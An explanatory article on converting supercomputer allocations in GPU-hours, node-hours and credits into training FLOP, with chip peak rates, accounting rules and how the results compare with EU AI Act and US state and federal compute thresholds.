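# Converting GPU-hour and node-hour grants into training FLOP

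## What does a grant of GPU-hours or node-hours give its holder?

A supercomputer allocation is an amount of machine time that a public program grants to a research project. The holder can run jobs on a shared machine until the time runs out, but receives no money or hardware. Programs state the amount in GPU-hours, node-hours or their own credits. Lawmakers and researchers who follow advanced AI models instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. EU rules set a threshold at 10^25 operations, and some US rules set one at 10^26. Comparing a grant with these thresholds requires converting hours into operations, and the result depends on the chip and on how much of its peak speed a real training run reaches.

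A GPU-hour is the use of one accelerator for one hour, and a node-hour is the use of one whole node for one hour, whether or not the holder keeps the hardware busy. An accelerator is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which now do most AI training. A node is one server, usually with four to eight accelerators as well as ordinary processors (CPUs) and memory. A supercomputer is a large number of nodes on a fast network. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* lists 9,856 nodes for Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and LUMI's *GPU nodes* lists 2,978 for the GPU part of LUMI, in Finland.

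A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and speeds in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Hardware makers often write FLOPS for the speed, which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* calls this quantity a petaflops-day and rounds it to 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a database of how much computation went into notable AI models.

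### How many chips are in a node-hour

Isambard-AI, a British machine in Bristol, has four Nvidia GH200 units in each node. Each unit pairs one H100 GPU with one CPU, so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours under the rule in Isambard's *Accounting*. Some UK funders award time in GPU-hours, but the user portal uses node-hours, so an award of 10,000 GPU-hours appears there as 2,500 node-hours. Perlmutter, which the US Department of Energy's NERSC centre runs in California, also has four GPUs per node, according to the worked examples in NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has six Intel GPUs per node, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview*.

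AMD's MI250X, the accelerator in both LUMI and Frontier, is a single module containing two dies, separate pieces of silicon with 64 GB of memory each. Whether it counts as one GPU or two depends on local convention. LUMI's *Billing policy* defines a GPU-hour as the use of a whole module for an hour, so a node-hour is four GPU-hours, and a job that takes one die on a shared partition uses half a GPU-hour per hour. LUMI's job scheduler, though, lists each die as a GPU, and software queries return eight GPUs per node. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility also calls each die a GPU throughout its guide, so by that count a Frontier node, with the same four modules, has eight GPUs.

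A hypothetical grant of 500,000 node-hours comes to 2 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and 4 million on Frontier. Nodes on both machines hold four accelerator packages, but Oak Ridge counts each Frontier package as two GPUs. Counting each package as one GPU, as LUMI's billing does, gives 2 million GPU-hours on Frontier too.

| Machine | Accelerators per node | 500,000 node-hours, in whole accelerators | The same grant, in dies |
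|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 4 Nvidia GH200 | 2 million hours | 2 million hours |
| Perlmutter (GPU nodes) | 4 Nvidia A100 | 2 million hours | 2 million hours |
| Frontier | 4 AMD MI250X | 2 million hours | 4 million hours |
| LUMI (GPU nodes) | 4 AMD MI250X | 2 million hours | 4 million hours |
| Aurora | 6 Intel Max 1550 | 3 million hours | 6 million hours |

A GPU-hour on an MI250X machine can mean an hour on a module or an hour on one of its two dies, and either count works if it is multiplied by the speed of the same unit. Oak Ridge lists a peak 64-bit speed of 47.8 TFLOP/s for the module and 23.9 TFLOP/s for each die (1 TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). Two million module-hours at 47.8 TFLOP/s give the same total as four million die-hours at 23.9 TFLOP/s. Multiplying the four million die-hours by the module's speed gives twice the arithmetic that the hardware can do. A GPU-hour figure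 for an MI250X machine is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two unless its author states which unit it counts.

A node-hour can also include no accelerator. NERSC charges one node-hour for an hour on a Perlmutter CPU node, but takes it from a separate pool that projects cannot exchange for GPU time. Isambard 3, the sister machine of Isambard-AI, has no GPUs.

### Credits and service units

Some programs grant credits that the holder exchanges for time on a particular machine. ACCESS, a program of the US National Science Foundation, awards credits worth about one core-hour each (an hour on one core of a CPU) and exchanges them at a fixed rate for each machine, according to its *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. A GPU-hour takes more credits than a core-hour, and the number varies by machine, so a credit total cannot be converted into FLOP without knowing the machine and its rate. University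 of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* gives an example rate of 1,000 credits for 7 GPU-hours on DeltaAI. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, owns DeltaAI and allocates it in H100 GPU-hours, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*. At Michigan's example rate, 1,000 GPU-hours take about 143,000 credits, though ACCESS may have changed the rate since.

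NCSA grants time on its other machine, Delta, in hours on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. Projects can spend those hours on other GPUs at a rate based on each GPU's "relative cost". According to ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)*, an hour on an H200, a later chip, uses three A100-hours, so a grant of 3,000 Delta units gives its holder either 3,000 A100-hours or 1,000 H200-hours. This factor of three can't be used to calculate FLOP, because it is based on cost and need not match the ratio of the two chips' speeds.

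Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions in New York State, similarly charges one service unit per GPU-hour on its Alpha system and two on Beta, according to its *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*. The rate doubles for priority access and halves for shared access. Finland's national centre, CSC, charges 200 billing units per GPU-hour, so a million billing units comes to 5,000 GPU-hours. In each case, the first step is to divide the grant by the units charged per GPU-hour to get hours on a named chip.

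### What the operator deducts

Operators charge for the resources a job keeps from other users, which can differ a good deal from how much the job computes. On Frontier, the charge is the number of nodes requested multiplied by the time between the job's start and end, so a job that holds six nodes for an hour is charged six node-hours even if it uses only two CPU cores on each. A job that crashes because of a bug in the user's program is charged, but one that leaves no end record because the system failed is not. A project that reserves nodes in advance is charged for the whole window, so a reservation of 2,000 nodes for eight hours uses 16,000 node-hours of the allocation even if the nodes sit idle.

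Memory and CPU cores can also use up a GPU grant. Isambard charges a job for its largest share of the node's GPUs, cores or memory, so a job with two of the four GPUs and all 288 cores is charged for the full node. On LUMI's shared partitions, a job that uses one die for 24 hours is normally charged 12 GPU-hours, but it is charged 24 if it also takes 128 GB of memory.

NERSC multiplies the node-hours a job uses on Perlmutter by a factor that depends on the queue, so the invented grant of 500,000 node-hours can provide very different amounts of computing. In the regular queue, NERSC charges half the normal rate for jobs on 128 or more GPU nodes. Since 128 nodes hold 512 GPUs, a large training run could easily qualify, and the grant would then provide 1 million actual node-hours, or 4 million GPU-hours. The premium queue charges double the normal rate until a project has used a fifth of its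 allocation there, and four times the normal rate after that. Used entirely on premium jobs, the same grant provides 150,000 node-hours, or 600,000 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of what it provides at the half rate. For jobs in a queue that NERSC may interrupt, GPU nodes are charged at a quarter of the normal rate after the first two hours.

Some computing centres also let a project use more hours than it was awarded. Oak Ridge lets a project that has used up its time keep running at lower priority, and NERSC has a free, very low-priority queue for such projects. Isambard, by contrast, starts a new job only if the project has enough credit to finish it, and any hours left when a project ends are lost. The award is therefore a good first estimate of the hours a project had, but the hours it used are recorded in the machine's accounts.

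### From chip time to operations

Once the grant is in hours on a named chip, the hardware formula turns it into training compute:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilization, the share of the peak rate that the run reaches. N × L is chip-time, so a grant of 1,000 GPU-hours enters the formula as 1,000 × 3,600 chip-seconds. At the same U, the formula gives the same C for 1,000 chips running for one hour as for 10 chips running for 100 hours. In practice U may differ, because chips that exchange data over a network spend time waiting.

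The peak rate H depends on precision, the number of bits in each number, because a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. The peak used should be the one for the precision in which the model trained. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, a FLOP counts the same at every precision, whether 16-bit or 32-bit. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one Nvidia V100 but did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's special matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details alone could change the result fourfold.

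Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization (U) of large distributed training runs. Much of the loss comes from network delays and from memory that is too slow to keep the processor supplied with data. For example, OpenAI reported that training the largest version of its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit precision, for which the V100's peak is 125 TFLOP/s, and a utilization of 0.3. Multiplying the V100-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak and the utilization gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

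Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany converts requests for computing time into units of 10^18 peak FLOP so that it can add them up, but it grants and accounts for the time in core-hours, according to its *Apply for computing time* as it stood in May 2024. It adopted the FLOP unit because a core-hour means very different amounts of computing on different parts of its machines. The centre's *New GCS Large-Scale Projects Started in May 2021* (2021) classes a project on its JUWELS machine as large-scale if it uses at least 45 × 10^21 FLOP a year. That figure counts operations at theoretical peak, which is equivalent to setting U at 1. At 35% utilization, the same machine time would yield about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, provided the peak refers to the precision of the training run.

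### Counting operations from the model

The architecture formula ignores the hardware and starts from the model and its data:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text, counted again each time the model trains on them. Epoch AI uses training examples and epochs (full passes over the data) instead of tokens in the same formula.

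The 6 is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model computes its prediction. A layer that connects N inputs to M outputs has N × M parameters, and each requires one multiplication by an input and one addition to a running sum, or two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to correct the model by computing how the error changes with each layer's parameters and with the layer's input. It passes the second result back to the previous layer. Computing each result takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter, for a total of six. Updating the parameters adds little, since developers usually make one update for a large batch of tokens.

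Chips perform the multiplication and the addition in a single instruction, a fused multiply-add, which some authors and measuring tools count as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two because manufacturers usually do so when they state peak rates. To calculate utilization, the model's operations and the chip's peak rate must be counted the same way. Counting each multiply-add in the model as one operation but as two in the peak rate gives half the true utilization.

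The formula is a rule of thumb, and it gives a figure over a third too high for the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model behind today's language models. Counting layer by layer, Epoch AI finds that the forward pass takes 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token. The developers trained the model for 300,000 steps with batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens in total. Multiplying that total by three times the forward-pass FLOP per token gives 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. The model has about 210 million parameters, so the formula gives about 9.5 × 10^18. The excess comes from the word embeddings, tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. They hold 62 million parameters and need no arithmetic, and without them the formula gives about 6.8 × 10^18. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the formula should count only the parameters that are active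 for a token.

When it has the details, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because the hardware formula usually needs a guess at utilization. Before a run starts, the holder of a grant can use only the hardware formula. After the run, the holder can check the two formulas against each other by dividing the architecture formula's operation count by N × L × H, which gives the utilization the run achieved.

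For 1,000 GPU-hours on H100-class chips, with a peak rate of about 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization, the hardware formula gives

1,000 × 3,600 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 1.25 × 10^21 FLOP

or 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP for each of these reference GPU-hours. On Isambard-AI the grant would appear in the portal as 250 node-hours. By the architecture formula it is enough to train a model of one billion parameters on about 208 billion tokens.

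## Where do EU and US rules draw their lines, and for whom?

The EU imposes legal duties on AI developers of any size at two training-compute thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The three states impose some duties on every developer above it but keep their heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. No US federal law sets a compute threshold, although a bill in Congress would.

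### The EU's indicative mark at 10^23

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has been in force since August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

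The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The EU AI Act itself gives no compute figure for "general-purpose". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

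The condition about output matters a good deal for public supercomputers because many of their projects have nothing to do with language. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include one for weather patterns or physical systems and one for chess, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only turns text into speech also falls outside, because its range of tasks is too narrow. But a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if, exceptionally, it does a wide range of tasks well.

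The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the typical compute for a model of one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the architecture formula, that is enough to train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens. An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because academic groups and non-profits had trained several of its reference models below 10^23 only for research, and it did not consider those models representative of what the Act should cover.

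Above the threshold, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but the provider must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's parameters free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Some academic groups allow only non-commercial use of their models, so they do not get the exemption.

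### What changes above 10^25

The second EU line is in Article 51(2) of the Act itself. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The total can include work outside the main run, such as generating synthetic training data. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classed as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights.

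Providers in this class must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Protecting the infrastructure is awkward when a model is trained on a public machine, because the machine belongs to a computing centre with many other users. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins when its large pre-training run starts (the long first run that builds general abilities), so the security duty can apply during the months the model is on a shared system.

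The open-source exemptions do not apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a provider that publishes such a model's parameters under a free licence still has the full documentation duties as well as the systemic-risk duties.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to questions about their safety measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Being questioned does not imply a breach. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

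A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be classed as having systemic risk, because the European Commission can designate models on other grounds. A project that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the project can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not. A project that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties, even if its own compute is well under 10^25 FLOP. The Commission noted in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to exceed the threshold.

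### Whether a grant can start the two-week clock

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or within two weeks of when "it becomes known" that the model will pass it. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, explains that training takes planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can know before the run ends whether its model will pass the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

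The recital's wording could easily describe a supercomputer award, since a project may not know that its training run will go ahead until it receives one. But the guidelines do not mention public grants, and the size of a grant does not show that any one model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which is what the provider has to know. A holder who trains ten separate models at 2 × 10^24 FLOP each uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but none of the models reaches the threshold. A grant for climate simulation does not start the notification period, whatever its size.

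The most natural reading is that the clock starts once the holder has the machine time and a training plan estimated to use more than 10^25 FLOP. That could be the day the award arrives if the project applied to train one very large model, but a project with a general allocation would reach that point later, on the day it decides what to train.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training on a second grant can push the model over the threshold and start the notification period. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the method. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error.

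The provider, not the computing centre that supplied the hours, has the duty to notify. Public allocations often go to consortia, in which case the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though the provider may instead be the consortium itself.

### Models that stay in the laboratory

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(6) separately exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research. A university group that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP, studies it and never releases it therefore has a strong case that these duties do not apply.

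The case gets weaker once the model is released. The Commission lists a model's first upload to a public repository for download in the EU as an example of placing it on the market, even if the download is free. Internal use can also count if the model is essential to a service for others. It is still arguable whether a university that publishes a model without any business purpose acts "in the course of a commercial activity", which is part of the Act's definition of supply. The Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment.

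The notice can also fall due before training is complete, when no model is on any market and the research exclusion might seem to apply. The guidelines' transitional rules make this somewhat clearer, since notice is expected from providers who train "with a view to placing the model on the market". This clearly includes a company that plans a product. It is less clear whether it includes a research group that will decide about release only after seeing the results, and such a group would be prudent to ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, before the run.

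### Contesting the presumption

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be in the systemic-risk class. The provider can try to rebut this by sending arguments with its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk, and can support them with actual or forecast benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for leaving the class, because it considers that a model with mitigations still has risks that need managing.

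The duties continue after the provider files its arguments and end only if the Commission accepts them. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class.

High-impact capabilities are judged against the best current models, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise over time. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, well behind the leading commercial systems, should have a better argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities than it would have had for the same model in 2023. The provider would still have to make that argument and meet the obligations in the meantime, which is a lot of work for a research group.

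### Pressure to raise the EU line

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts under powers that the main law gives it. The Commission is to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by the following April, although tens of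 models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

The consolidated text of the Act dated 27 July 2026, which includes the EU's 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A grant holder planning a run should therefore use that figure, though the Commission can change it without reopening the Act.

### The US state line at 10^26

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the Department of Commerce on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

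California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same number and the same phrase. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU text mentions only floating-point operations.

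California defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained such a model, or who has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute. An award of machine time alone does not make the recipient a frontier developer, so the EU's trigger can come earlier than California's.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who raise concerns.

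The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

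A research institute or small university could thus train a model with 10^26 operations and have to give California a transparency report and incident reports, but face none of the framework duties or civil penalties. SB 53 doesn't exempt universities, though, and the University of California takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. The law doesn't specify whether tuition, hospital income or research grants count as gross revenues, or whether a state university is a "person". Only small institutions can therefore rely on the revenue test to exempt them from the framework duties and penalties.

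SB 53 also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it. California could therefore both grant machine time and regulate what recipients train with it. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it.

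New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the California model. Illinois's thresholds and definitions are close to those of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both states require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers in Illinois must file disclosure statements from January 2027 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

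Illinois also goes further than the others on audits by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. This is a first in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

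### Federal bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, it would place duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix gives no compute figure. The sponsors then split the package into separate bills and put its safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

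The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set the federal threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later substantial modifications, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Its size tests differ from those in the states. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would face assessments by licensed verification organisations.

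The spending test would suit universities better than a revenue test does. A big university easily exceeds $50 million in revenue, but hardly any spend $1 billion on AI in three years. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", so time granted free on a public supercomputer would probably not add to the holder's total. A Commerce Department official could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them.

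In September the bill was still in committee and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. It describes new rules on audits, incidents and state laws, but no change to the compute threshold. Another federal draft, from October 2026, reportedly sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. That figure is unconfirmed, but it would match the EU's threshold and bring the federal one within reach of grants a tenth of the size. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

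| Line (FLOP) | Law | Status in late 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23, with text, speech, image or video output | EU AI Act, as the Commission's guidelines interpret it | Duties apply; the figure is indicative | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; fewer for open-source models |
| More than a third of the original model's compute | Same guidelines, for those who modify a model | Indicative | Duties of a provider, including systemic-risk duties if the original model has them |
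| More than 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | In force, with fines possible since August 2026; the Commission can change the figure | Notice within two weeks, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security; no open-source exemptions |
| More than 10^26 | California SB 53 | In force | All: transparency and incident reports. Above $500 million revenue: risk framework, with civil penalties |
| More than 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, with incident reports in 72 hours |
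| More than 10^26 | Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; first filings due from January 2027 | Similar to New York; yearly audit above $500 million revenue, from 2028 |
| More than 10^26 | FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill in committee, under revision | Risk framework and yearly audit for large developers |
| More than 10^26 | 2023 executive order (federal) | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the Department of Commerce |

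## How much arithmetic can one GPU-hour deliver at most?

An hour on an H100-class GPU delivers at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. This maximum is the chip's peak rate, H in the hardware formula, multiplied by 3,600 seconds. Real runs reach only part of it, and the reference GPU-hour of 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP assumes 35%. For other accelerators in public machines, the maximum is between about 1.1 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^18 FLOP. Manufacturers publish several peak rates for each chip, and using the wrong one can make an estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

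### Why one chip has several peak rates

Nvidia lists three peak BF16 rates for the A100: 39 TFLOP/s on its ordinary cores, 312 TFLOP/s on its Tensor Cores and 624 TFLOP/s on its Tensor Cores with sparse data. Tensor Cores are circuits that multiply small matrices (blocks of numbers) in one step. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, so the ordinary-core rate is far too low to use as the maximum. AMD and Intel build similar circuits. AMD labels their speeds "matrix", and Intel calls the circuits XMX engines.

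The sparse rate is too high for nearly all training. It assumes that half of the model's parameters are zero, two in every group of four. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but Nvidia counts them as done, which doubles the advertised speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of the EU's threshold for the Commission's research service, recommends counting only operations on nonzero parameters. Under that rule, the dense rate is the right ceiling even for a model that uses this pattern, because the chip never performs the extra operations counted in the sparse rate.

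The number format matters as much as the type of core, since the peak rate usually doubles each time the bits halve. Intel's Max 1550, the accelerator in Aurora, shows where such figures come from. Each of its cores does 4,096 operations per clock cycle in BF16 and 8,192 on 8-bit integers, according to Intel. The chip has 128 cores and a maximum clock of 1,600 MHz, so its BF16 peak is

128 × 4,096 × 1.6 × 10^9 ≈ 839 × 10^12 FLOP/s

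or 839 TFLOP/s, which matches the figure that Intel gave at the launch, as reported in HotHardware's *Intel Unveils Xeon CPU Max And Data Center GPU Max*. At the chip's base clock of 900 MHz the same sum gives only 472 TFLOP/s. Nvidia also calculates the A100's peaks at the higher "boost" clock. A peak rate therefore assumes a clock speed that a chip may not hold through months of heavy work.

### The chips in public machines

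The table lists peak rates without sparsity. Where a maker gives separate 64-bit speeds for ordinary cores and matrix circuits, the matrix speed is in brackets. The last column is the BF16 peak multiplied by 3,600 seconds.

| Accelerator | FP64, TFLOP/s | BF16, TFLOP/s | FP8, TFLOP/s | FLOP per hour at BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 9.7 (19.5) | 312 | none | 1.12 × 10^18 |
| AMD MI250X, whole module | 47.9 (95.7) | 383 | none | 1.38 × 10^18 |
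| Intel Max 1550 | 52 | 839 | none | 3.02 × 10^18 |
| AMD MI300A | 61.3 (122.6) | 981 | 1,961 | 3.53 × 10^18 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) or GH200 | 34 (67) | 989 | 1,979 | 3.56 × 10^18 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, one GPU of a GB200 | 40 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, one GPU of a GB300 | 1.4 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 2,517 | 5,033 | 9.06 × 10^18 |

The A100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet and the MI250X figures from AMD's product page. The A100, the MI250X and the Max 1550 have no FP8 rate because their makers list 8-bit arithmetic only for integers. The MI300A, used in El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, combines a GPU and 24 CPU cores in one package. The MI300A and MI355X rows come from AMD's brochure for the whole family, which lists dense and sparse rates separately.

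Nvidia's H100 page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16 with an asterisk, and that figure includes sparsity. The dense rate is half that, 989.5, which is why some documents give 989 and others 990. The GH200 data sheet lists the sparse figure first, while the A100's lists the dense figure first, so a reader who always takes the first number will overstate the GH200's dense rate by a factor of two.

For Blackwell, the generation after the H100, Nvidia gives speeds for a rack of 72 GPUs and for a "superchip" of two, but not for one GPU. The GB200 rack is listed at 360 PFLOP/s in BF16 (1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s), or 5 PFLOP/s per GPU. That figure includes sparsity, so the dense rate is 2.5 PFLOP/s per GPU. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's page for the sister rack, confirms in a footnote that Nvidia's Tensor Core figures include sparsity unless marked otherwise. The GB200 rack's listed 8-bit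 speed also suggests this, because it equals the dense 4-bit speed of 720 PFLOP/s, and 4-bit arithmetic would bring no gain if both figures were dense.

H100 versions differ in peak speed. The SXM version, which fits Nvidia's large training servers, reaches 989 TFLOP/s. The NVL version, a plug-in card with a lower power limit, reaches about 836 TFLOP/s, so it can deliver at most 3.0 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

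The choice of machine can change a grant's FLOP ceiling fourfold. The hypothetical grant of 500,000 node-hours has a BF16 ceiling of about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP on Perlmutter, 2.8 × 10^24 on LUMI or Frontier, 7.1 × 10^24 on Isambard-AI and 9.1 × 10^24 on Aurora, whose nodes hold six accelerators instead of four. The reference GPU-hour cannot be substituted for an A100-hour, because an A100 running at its peak rate does less arithmetic in an hour than an H100 does at 35% of its peak.

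### Speeds from supercomputer rankings

The TOP500 list, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, times each machine on a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). Simulations of weather or nuclear reactions often need that precision, but training does not. An H100 has an FP64 peak of 34 TFLOP/s on its ordinary cores and 67 on its Tensor Cores. Its BF16 peak is 29 times the first figure and 15 times the second. Converting 1,000 GPU-hours at 35% utilization with the 34 TFLOP/s figure gives 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, but the correct result is 1.25 × 10^21.

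The factor needed to correct this mistake varies by chip, because chips differ in how much of their silicon they devote to 64-bit work. BF16 is four to eight times faster than FP64 on the MI250X, 16 times faster on Intel's Max 1550 and over 60 times faster on a GB200. The gap is widest on the GB300, which was built mainly for AI. Nvidia lists 100 TFLOP/s of FP64 for the entire 72-GPU rack, and the rack's dense BF16 speed is 1,800 times that.

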